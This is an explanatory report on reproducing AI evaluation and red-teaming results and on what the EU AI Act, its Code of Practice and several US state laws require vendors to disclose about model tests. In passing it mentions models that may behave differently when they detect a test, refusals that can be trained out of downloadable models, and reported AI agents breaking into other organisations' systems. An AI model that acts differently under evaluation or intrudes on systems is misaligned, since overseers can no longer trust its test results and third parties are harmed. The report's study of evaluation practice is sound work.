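# Reproducing AI evaluation and red-teaming results under disclosure rules

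## What it means to reproduce an AI test result

Companies that develop AI models publish test results with them, typically scores on mathematics or programming problems and figures for how often the model helps with requests it should refuse. Other companies sell testing tools or services and publish results too. In this report, "vendor" means either kind of company, and "third party" means anyone outside them who checks a result. Reproducing a result means, roughly, running the test again from outside the vendor and getting an answer that agrees with the published one.

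AI testing mostly lacks the long-settled practices that older sciences have for reproducing results. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST wrote in 2026 that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Meanwhile, the law has started to call for such practices. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, lists reproducibility among the things a model evaluation must demonstrate.

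In a hypothetical example, a vendor tries each of 200 harmful requests once on its model and reports that the model answered 12 of them, a rate of 6%.

### The parts of a test

That 6% depends on the whole test setup, including the model. A model is a large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. Vendors revise their models, sometimes without changing the product's name, so a checkable claim has to refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version with a name and a date. The result can also depend on which company runs the snapshot. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI tested several openly downloadable models through different hosting companies on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Scores differed between hosts for every model, and some hosts returned empty answers or cut long ones short.

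Vendors usually add safeguards, which are technical measures to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model, such as training it to refuse or running a separate filter on inputs or outputs. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, tells testers to document whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice. A test with the filters off measures what the model itself will do, while a test with them on measures what a customer can get. If the vendor's 6% came from the filtered product and a third party tests the bare model, the third party will probably find a higher rate even if both tests were done correctly.

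The success rate also depends on the mix of tasks, here the 200 requests, which stand in for the much larger number of things someone might ask. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss an earlier study that put 160 undisguised "harmful" requests to several models. Between 31% and 52% succeeded, depending on the model, but the rate reached 80 to 94% in some categories, including adult content. A vendor could therefore change its own figure substantially just by changing the share of each category.

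The harness is the software that feeds tasks to the model, gives it tools and collects its outputs. For a plain question, it is little more than a template around the text. When Epoch AI tried different templates and temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is) on GPQA Diamond, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could easily be chance with 198 questions. The harness matters more for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools, because it supplies the tools as well as the wording. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, switching the harness alone changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On another agent benchmark, the vendor MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the generic one.

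Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. With too little elicitation, the score understates what the model can do. If the tester tunes the prompts on the same questions used for the final score, the score overstates it. The International Network describes this kind of tuning as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field, and suggests holding back 20 to 30% of the questions until tuning is finished.

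The number of tries matters at least as much. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because, in a published comparison of two attack methods, one method got 392 tries per request, the other got one, and the first was judged more effective. The 6% claim therefore depends on each request having been tried only once.

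Last comes the judge: the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. Judges err in two ways, by missing real answers and by flagging refusals as answers. If the model truly answers a share *α* of the requests, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = (share of real answers the judge catches) × *α* + (share of refusals it wrongly flags) × (1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems each misbehave half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge overcounts misbehavior in one system and undercounts it in the other, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%. When the true rate is low, false alarms cause most of the error. A judge that mistook three refusals in every hundred for answers would produce about six of the vendor's twelve.

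### Evaluation and red teaming

An evaluation uses fixed tasks and a scoring rule to measure what a model can do or tends to do. Red teaming is a search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model or system misbehave. In practice people blur the two. Georgetown University's CSET (2025), reporting on a workshop of testers from academia, government and industry, noted that many use "red teaming" interchangeably with capability elicitation, or to mean measuring some aspect of performance.

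Red-teaming produces a different kind of result from a fixed test. A red team that finds a working attack has shown that a weakness exists, and a third party can check this by trying the same attack. Finding nothing shows much less because, as CSET notes, red-teaming cannot guarantee that no weakness exists. A third party also cannot repeat the search exactly as it would a fixed test, because the outcome depends on who searched, for how long and with what ideas. Reproduction gets harder when a vendor reports the search as a number, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attacked requests, judged to have made the model misbehave. A vendor that publishes this rate is publishing a measurement and should disclose how it was made.

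The 12-in-200 test has a fixed list and a scoring rule, so it is an evaluation, although the International Network classifies refusal tests like this as red teaming. An outsider should look at what the vendor did and pay little attention to the label.

### Rerun, reproduction and independent replication

A rerun repeats the vendor's own test using the vendor's materials, including the same 200 requests, harness, settings and judge. It is a reproduction if a third party carries it out and gets a result consistent with the vendor's. An independent replication tests the same claim with materials the third party built itself, so it would use a new list of harmful requests and probably a new judge.

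"Reproducibility" and "replicability" need definitions here because scientists have used them in contradictory ways. The computing society ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* uses "reproducibility" when an independent group obtains the result with the original authors' materials and "replicability" when the group develops its own. ACM used the opposite definitions until 2020, according to its notice *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes nearly the same distinction as ACM's current definitions, between reusing the original data and code and collecting new data.

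A rerun is a good way to expose mistakes and selective reporting. If the vendor ran its test five times and published the lowest figure, or dropped the requests that went badly, an outsider with the full materials will tend to get a higher number. Honest errors turn up too. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) re-examined his own study, which had ranked eight models by how consistently they recovered the structure of a prompt. Some model-prompt pairs had more than one set of measurements, and two equally defensible rules for merging them gave different figures for four of the eight models. The documentation also described a tolerance as relative when the code treated it as absolute, a difference that changed the number of cases counted as stable from 80 to 50 out of 98. Sarkar found both problems from stored outputs and code, without any new queries, but nobody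 could have found them from the published ranking.

A rerun uses the vendor's choices, so if the 200 requests are unusually easy to refuse, the third party will get 6% as well. An independent replication is a stronger test in that it shows whether the claim holds with different materials, but a failure is harder to interpret. If the third party's own list gives 20%, the vendor's list may have been too easy, the new list may contain requests that most people would not call harmful, or the new judge may flag responses too readily. The National Academies note that a failed replication does not necessarily mean that something is wrong, and that whether a result has been replicated may be a matter of degree. Where the materials are available, it therefore makes sense to do the rerun first. If it gives 6%, a bungled or doctored run becomes an unlikely explanation for any gap between the vendor's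 result and the replication.

Many real checks fall between the two. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models, one per developer, with its own runs, which used the public questions but Epoch's own set-up. Seven of the published scores came from the developers and one from an outside evaluator that the model's developer endorsed. The largest gap was 2.8 percentage points, and no gap was statistically significant. This is reassuring about those developers on that benchmark, but it is little evidence about refusal rates, where the requests are often secret and the judge must do more than check a multiple-choice answer.

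### Why a reproducible result can still be wrong

A test is valid if it measures what people take it to measure, and it can give consistent results between runs without being valid. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing of interest. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% offered at least some evidence of it.

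Vendors reported scores on SWE-bench Verified for years. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 problems, ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A third party who reran the benchmark perfectly would have marked the same correct programs wrong.

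A similar problem arises in refusal tests. In the earlier study of 160 requests, political activities had the highest attack success rate on two OpenAI models, at over 80%. The study presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy and found that complying with one would be a clear violation, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. Anyone could rerun those ten requests and get a similarly high rate, but that would not show that the models had failed to enforce the policy.

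A test can also be sound in itself but mislead about real use. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, list reproducibility separately from internal validity (the result is true within the test) and external validity (it carries over to real use). They illustrate external validity with Meta's test of whether its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests. They argue that the result is a poor guide to the model's real-world risk because anyone can download the model and cheaply train the refusals away. A newer worry is that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. A rerun would contain the same cues, so it might well reproduce the same good behaviour.

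### Who wants to reproduce a result, and why

In a call for comments on draft guidance, NIST (2026) lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and researchers among the users of evaluation reports. Auditors and regulators use them too, and these groups have different needs.

A researcher deciding whether to build on the result or dispute it will usually want both a rerun and a replication. A buyer deciding whether to put the model into a product may need only the replication. For a bank's customer-service assistant, the vendor's 200 requests may matter less than 200 that the bank's own customers might send, so the bank may reasonably skip the rerun and replicate the test with its own prompts and filters in place. An auditor deciding whether to endorse the vendor's account needs the rerun first.

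Auditors cannot assume that vendors will let them replicate evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's safety framework at 25% on third-party replication because the company did not explicitly commit to having any evaluation replicated unless its internal Safety Advisory Group asked for it.

A regulator's decision has the most serious consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, as Paskov and colleagues read it, evaluation results could plausibly lead the authorities to demand safety measures, withdraw a model from the market or impose a fine. A regulator needs to know whether the vendor reported its test truthfully and whether the test supports the vendor's conclusion. A successful rerun answers only the first question.

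### What to settle before testing the claim

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, use a near twin of the invented claim as an illustration: a model that refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a public benchmark. To check it, they say, an outsider needs the prompts, the judging protocol, the model version and the scoring rubric, and vendors typically withhold the prompts and leave out the instructions to raters. The vendor's statement about the 12 requests gives the counts and the number of tries. It leaves these questions open:

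1. Is the vendor claiming only that the model answered 12 of these 200 requests, or that the model is safe enough to release? A rerun can test the first. The second also needs an argument about why 6% is low enough.
2. Which snapshot did the vendor test, and was it the version that customers now use, an earlier one, or one with its refusals deliberately weakened?
3. Which safeguards were on?
4. Where did the 200 requests come from, and by what standard is each of them harmful?
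5. What did the harness add, including any standing instructions to the model, and what were the temperature and the other settings?
6. Did the vendor send the requests plainly or disguise them, and did it adjust its wording or its safeguards on the same 200?
7. Who or what was the judge, what counted as "answered" when the model gave half an answer, and how often did the judge agree with people?
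8. What happened to blank outputs and technical errors? In a test of ability they normally count against the model. In a refusal test a blank can pass for a refusal and make the model look safer.
9. What result would count as agreement with 6%? The third party should write this down before its first run, because after seeing 9% it is easy to argue either way.

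## What vendors must disclose, and who gets to see it

A third party cannot answer most of those nine questions without the vendor's help. The European Union and three US states have passed laws requiring AI developers, mainly the largest, to disclose something about how they test their models. Typically the public gets a summary, and a regulator or an auditor can see more. As of December 2026, none of these laws gives the public enough information to rerun a test.

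These laws bind developers of models, so a company that only sells testing tools or red-teaming services has no obligations under them. The US laws cover only tests for very large harms. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for instance, a "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A law like this would cover the vendor's 6% figure if the 200 requests were about biological weapons, but not if they were about credit-card fraud.

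### The EU's AI Act

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the EU market must keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results. They must give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Most free and open-source models are exempt. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing, which includes red teaming.

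Annex XI sets out what the documentation must contain. For models with systemic risk, providers must describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit. Providers that did adversarial testing must describe that in detail too.

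A vendor could meet these requirements for the 6% test by explaining that its staff sent 200 requests in five categories, once each, and that a second model judged the answers against a written rubric. That description would answer several of the nine questions, but no one could rerun the test from it, because it leaves out the requests themselves, the harness code and the judge's instructions, which the annex does not list. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to even less information under Article 53, because Annex XII, which lists what they must receive, does not mention evaluation results.

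### What the Code of Practice adds

Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). One of its three chapters is for models with systemic risk.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the EU's definition of reproducibility. It is "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results using the same input data", code, computational techniques and evaluation conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can validate, reproduce or improve on the results. In this report's terms, this covers a rerun but not an independent replication.

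The glossary then gives examples of how a vendor may show reproducibility:

- successful peer review, or reproduction by independent third parties;
- secure release to the AI Office of adequate amounts of the evaluation data and code, with documentation of the methods, the computing environment and the elicitation techniques;
- use of publicly available programming interfaces, technical standards and tools.

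An "and/or" joins these items, so a vendor can apparently choose among them. Only the first item involves an outsider checking the result, and a peer reviewer may read the write-up without running anything. Releasing the data and code to the AI Office would let only the Office rerun the test. The third item is weak evidence by itself, because a vendor could send 200 secret requests through a public interface with a public harness, and nobody outside could repeat the test.

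Appendix 3.1 requires the evaluations in a full risk assessment to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Signatories must carry out a full assessment at least before they put a model on the market. The "lighter-touch" evaluations they run at other points, such as automated tests during training, do not have to be reproducible.

#### What the AI Office receives

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts that they are acting in good faith and they supply an interim report. Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the systemic risks. It must also describe each evaluation's tasks, how the vendor ran and scored it, and how the vendor elicited the model's abilities. Measure 7.1 also requires a description of the model versions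 and the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a user's input. The vendor may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss rare events. In the 200-request example, there is a 73% chance that they would include none of the 12 answered requests, so the Office could not tell whether the judge had counted them correctly. The Office would need 43 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The Code partly addresses this by requiring vendors to add any transcript that "materially" informs the understanding of a risk, which arguably covers all 12, and to supply a larger random sample if the Office asks.

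Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model's release, and to give it to the Office on request. This helps an investigator who takes up a claim years later. But the measure does not require vendors to keep the old snapshot running, and without it the evaluations cannot be rerun, however well they are documented.

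#### What everyone else receives

Under Measure 10.2, vendors need to publish a summarised version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They don't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already assessed. The summary gives "high-level descriptions" of the assessment results and the safeguards, but vendors may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safety or security measures. For a refusal test, vendors could remove the requests, the filters and the judge's instructions, which might leave only a statement that the model refused most harmful requests.

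Qualified outside testers get more. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model, unless it counts as similarly safe or safer, or the vendor looked for a qualified evaluator early on and failed to find one. Appendix 3.4 sets out what testers need, which includes:

- as appropriate, raw outputs and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- enough computing power for reruns;
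- enough time, with 20 business days given as suitable for most evaluations.

The AI Office has also held a workshop on which external evaluators should count as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* addresses the same question.

External evaluators must follow the same standards as the vendor's own team, but they don't have to repeat the vendor's tests, so an external evaluation is not necessarily a reproduction. Two of those standards could also make their results differ from the vendor's published ones. Testers must elicit the model at least as well as the relevant misusers could (Appendix 3.2) and test safeguards under attack (Appendix 3.3). A vendor that sent each request once, in plain words, ran a milder test than either appendix describes, so an external team that followed the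 appendices and got 30% would not have refuted the vendor's 6%.

Measure 3.5 is probably more useful for independent replication. After release, vendors must give an "adequate number" of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The vendor sets and publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, or delay publication by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. An evaluator with this access could send the model its own 200 requests and publish the rate.

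### Who has signed, and how enforcement stands

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta was not on the list, nor were DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the largest Chinese developers.

A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must show compliance by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. But it has not promised to show reproducibility as the Code defines it, so outsiders have fewer commitments to hold it to.

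The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. For models already on the market at that date, enforcement begins only in August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The vendor of an older model may therefore face no penalty yet for poor test records.

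For newer models, the AI Office's powers began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. A further regulation, in force since August 10, sets out how these evaluations work in practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, it covers, among other subjects, the technical means by which providers must give the Commission access to a model and the selection of independent experts. The AI Office is the best placed of the outsiders discussed here to rerun a vendor's test because it can require both the materials and the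 model.

The AI Office's publicly known enforcement so far consists of requests for information. The Office sent the first formal ones on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know, among other things, how much access developers give to external evaluators (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). If a company does not answer, the Commission can repeat the request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores the second one.

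*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Office has no power over testing because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Even if they are right about what happens during a test, vendors probably still have to document evaluation results, because that duty applies to the released model. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

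Documents may not show everything that shaped a result. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that a safety claim also rests on decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels providers to disclose these as decisions. The point about disclosure is a little too strong for companies that have signed the Code, since Measure 10.1 has them keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the Office on request. But it is accurate for the public. A reader of the 6% claim has no right to learn that the vendor stopped testing after the first run that came in under its threshold.

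### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first US state law of this kind. It applies to "frontier" developers, those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising these assessments, their results and how much third-party evaluators took part.

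SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. A vendor could report that it tested the model's willingness to help with biological weapons and that the results fell below its threshold, without giving the 6%, the 200 or the name of the snapshot. It may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers can therefore often tell that something is missing and roughly why. But the vendor makes the first decision about what to remove, and the law gives outside researchers no procedure for challenging it.

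New York's RAISE Act came closer to requiring reproducibility. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to record their specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep that record for as long as the model was in use plus five years. No other US provision discussed here bases the level of detail on what an outsider would need. But the duty was only to keep the record, so a researcher would have needed some other right to see it.

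Hochul signed the Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amending bill, S8828, became law in March 2026. The amendments rewrote the Act largely on the model of California's SB 53, with effect from January 1, 2027. SB 53 does not require replicable records, so a third party should assume that New York no longer requires them either, unless the amended statute shows otherwise. Summaries of the Act written before March 2026 are unreliable on this point.

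### Illinois

The Illinois Act (Public Act 104-0538, formerly SB 315) follows California's wording closely and adds two requirements relevant to verification. Large developers must provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", and they must hire an independent auditor every year.

The machine-readable format would help researchers collect every vendor's summaries automatically, compare them across models and notice if a figure changed after publication. But it adds no information. A data file with the entry "refusal test: passed" would be machine-readable, and the developer may make the same redactions as in California.

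The duty to publish a framework and the audits both start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The provision on transparency reports has no start date of its own, but large developers must summarise the assessments made under the framework.

Auditors see much more than the public. The developer must give them all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. The developer may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Under the Act, these protocols can include limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials, confidentiality terms, and a requirement to review the materials on the developer's premises. An auditor subject to all of these could read the 200 requests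 at the company but could not take them away to run elsewhere.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also get a redacted copy. If they obtain the full report or the auditor's working papers, the Act exempts both from the state's freedom-of-information law, so a researcher cannot use that law to get them.

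### Why a compliance audit need not rerun any test

The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act, which includes following its own framework. Because this concerns the developer's conduct, an auditor can usually determine it from documents and interviews.

Suppose the vendor's framework commits it to run the 200-request test on every new model, have a safety committee review the result and hold back any model that answers more than 10% of the requests. The auditor finds a dated log that records 12 answers in 200 tries, minutes that show the committee discussed them and a published summary that matches both. On this evidence the vendor complied. Now suppose the judge missed 20 answers, so the true rate was well over 10%. The log, minutes and summary would be the same, and the auditor could still correctly certify that the vendor followed its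 procedure, even though the procedure had produced a wrong number.

If a third party reran the test and got 9%, that would raise doubts about the 6%, but it would not show that the vendor had broken the Act. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A vendor that had honestly reported what its harness produced would probably qualify for this exemption.

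An auditor may still choose to rerun tests. US standards for financial audits recognise "reperformance", or repeating a procedure the client carried out, as a way to gather evidence, alongside inspecting records and interviewing staff. An Illinois auditor could argue that a rerun is reasonably necessary to judge whether the developer's internal controls work, though the developer might disagree. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but it is not allowed to make payment depend on the findings, and neither side is allowed a financial interest in the other. If the materials cannot leave the developer's premises, the auditor would have to rerun the test there, probably on the developer's own machines, and trust that they were running the stated snapshot.

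Even without rerunning a test, an auditor with complete logs can find problems that a rerun would miss, such as a vendor having skipped the test for one model. The audit report must describe its methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. A reader who wants to know whether the audit supports a particular number can first check there whether the auditor ran any tests.

### Bills that would license the checkers

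The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would go further. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill would apply much of the Illinois scheme nationally, with machine-readable reports for each new model and a yearly compliance audit for large developers. Its redaction rule is stricter in that a developer that redacted a publication would have to send the unredacted version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security without waiting for a request.

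Its more important addition is the "independent verification organization", a private body that the Commerce Department would license. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would have to retain one. The organization would judge whether the developer's safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, and report at least every six months. That judgment is different from checking whether the developer followed its own rules, and would be hard to make well from minutes and logs alone. To get a license, the organization would have to submit the benchmarks and methods it planned to use. It could lose the license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, which gives it a reason to run its own tests.

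The developer would also have to give the verifier broader access, including to unredacted materials, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary. It could restrict this access only through security rules "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to disclose any material limit on its access in its report. With these powers, the verifier could probably rerun the 6% test or replace it with a harder one, but the bill doesn't require it to do either. The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer, so outside researchers would not automatically learn what it found.

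Two California bills from the 2025–26 session also dealt with who may check a developer's claims. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. As introduced, neither bill would have required developers to publish their test materials. The session ended on August 31, 2026, so each bill is law only if the legislature passed it by then and the governor signed it.

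### Disclosure by contract

A buyer can ask for anything the vendor will agree to, so a contract can secure more information than any of these laws. Contracts are also the main way to get information from companies that sell red-teaming services, and about tests unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Governments have begun to use this power. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which tells federal agencies buying large language models to obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as model or system cards (the reports developers publish with a model). Agencies may seek more where they need it, including information about evaluations. The memorandum is mainly about political neutrality and accuracy, and a system card rarely contains enough information to rerun an evaluation. In Europe, model contract clauses for public buyers of AI require documentation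 and include a right to audit the supplier. The clauses are voluntary, and a right to audit has the limits just described unless the contract states that the auditor may repeat tests.

OWASP, a software-security non-profit, has published criteria that private buyers can use to evaluate AI red-teaming providers and tools. A provider that scores well on these criteria when bidding is obliged to meet them only if the buyer writes them into the contract.

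The bank from the earlier example could agree to buy only if it receives the 200 requests, the judge's instructions and the transcripts, and can rerun the test on the same snapshot for a fixed period. It should also settle whether it may show these materials to an outside expert, because vendors commonly insist on confidentiality and a bank may lack the staff to check the result itself. When it hires a red team, it needs to agree in advance who owns the attack prompts. Otherwise the red team can report an attack success rate but keep the attacks as a trade secret, and the bank won't be able to check the figure or test whether a later fix worked.

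Such terms help the buyer who negotiated them. A large bank or a government department may get them, but a small company that accepts the vendor's standard terms online will not. The bank usually keeps what it learns to itself, so its successful rerun does little for anyone else who reads the 6% figure.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who gets test information | What they get | What the vendor may withhold | Start date | Could they rerun the test? |
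|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55, Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Description of evaluation methods, results and adversarial testing | No general right to redact; authorities must protect confidential information | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026, or August 2027 for older models | Not from the annex's contents alone, but the AI Office can demand more and test the model itself |
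| Code of Practice, Model Report and Measure 10.1 | AI Office | Results, methods and at least five random samples per evaluation; detailed descriptions kept for ten years | In the Model Report, only what national security law requires | As for the AI Act; signatories only | Yes, if the vendor also supplies the data and code and the snapshot still exists |
| Code of Practice, Measure 10.2 | The public | High-level summary | Commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken safeguards | As for the AI Act; signatories only | No |
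| California SB 53 | The public | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Trade secrets; details that bear on cybersecurity, public safety or national security | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The public | Summaries, largely on California's model; the December 2025 text also required replicable test records | Largely as in California | January 2027 | Only if the record-keeping duty survived and the third party can obtain the record |
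| Illinois SB 315 | The public | Machine-readable summaries and a redacted audit report | As in California | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor | Unredacted materials reasonably necessary for a compliance audit | May restrict copying, note-taking and removal | January 2028 | Perhaps, on the vendor's premises; the Act does not require it |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed verifiers of the very largest developers | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | May impose narrowly tailored security rules | Not law | Probably; the bill does not require it |
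| Contract | The buyer | Whatever the parties agree | Whatever the parties agree | Date of the contract | Only if the terms cover the materials and the snapshot |

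## What a test record must contain before an outsider can rerun it

A test record is everything a vendor keeps about how it ran a test: the settings, the code, the inputs and outputs, and notes on what it tried and discarded. Disclosure laws require vendors to describe their tests, and sometimes to keep the descriptions for years, but let vendors decide much of the detail. An outsider rerunning the 6% test has to guess whatever the record lacks, and some wrong guesses could change the result by several percentage points.

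### The model and its settings

The record should identify the model snapshot and the company that hosted it. The vendor may have changed the model between testing and release. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask vendors to state whether the tested version was identical to the released one and, if not, to estimate how much the two differ in ability. Earlier versions are often less capable, so an outsider who tests the released model may get a higher score even if nobody made a mistake.

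The record should then list which safeguards were on. If that entry is missing, an outsider can't assume that safeguards lowered the score on a test of dangerous knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 model did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed the refusals also made the model less capable. The record should also give the number of refusals. If a model refuses 30 of 100 biology questions and gets 50 of the other 70 right, the vendor could report either 50% or 71%, depending on whether refusals count as wrong answers.

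The record must include the full system prompt, because even a line the tester never wrote can change the score. Many models receive the current date in their system prompt, often without the user seeing it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine openly downloadable models on standard benchmarks and varied only this date, between January 1 and December 31, 2024. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, a model's score on its best date was on average 2.5 percentage points higher than on its worst, and the largest gap was 6 points. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems that the models solve step by step, the average gap was almost 8 points and the largest was 14. This is probably because the date slightly changes the first few words of an answer, and in a long answer those words can lead to a different line of reasoning.

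These gaps are between the best and worst days of a whole year, so two runs on ordinary days would usually differ by much less. For one small model on one benchmark, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the average score. It was 0.61% when the number of requests processed at once was varied instead, so the date mattered only a little more than a setting that hardly anyone reports. But an outsider can't correct for the date, because one that raised one model's score was about as likely to lower another's.

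The same thing happened with GPT-5.1, where OpenAI's servers add the date and the user cannot edit it. Over one week in December 2025, the model's scores varied by up to 4%, but two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise testers to remove the date where they can, and otherwise to fix it and report it. With a model like GPT-5.1, a third party can only note the day of each run. The study did not include refusal tests, so it is unknown from this work whether the date would affect the 6%.

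The record must also include the sampling settings, such as temperature, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, more effort generally improves performance, especially in fields like advanced mathematics. A vendor that used the default settings should still record their values, since the defaults may be different a year later.

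### Tasks, tools and limits

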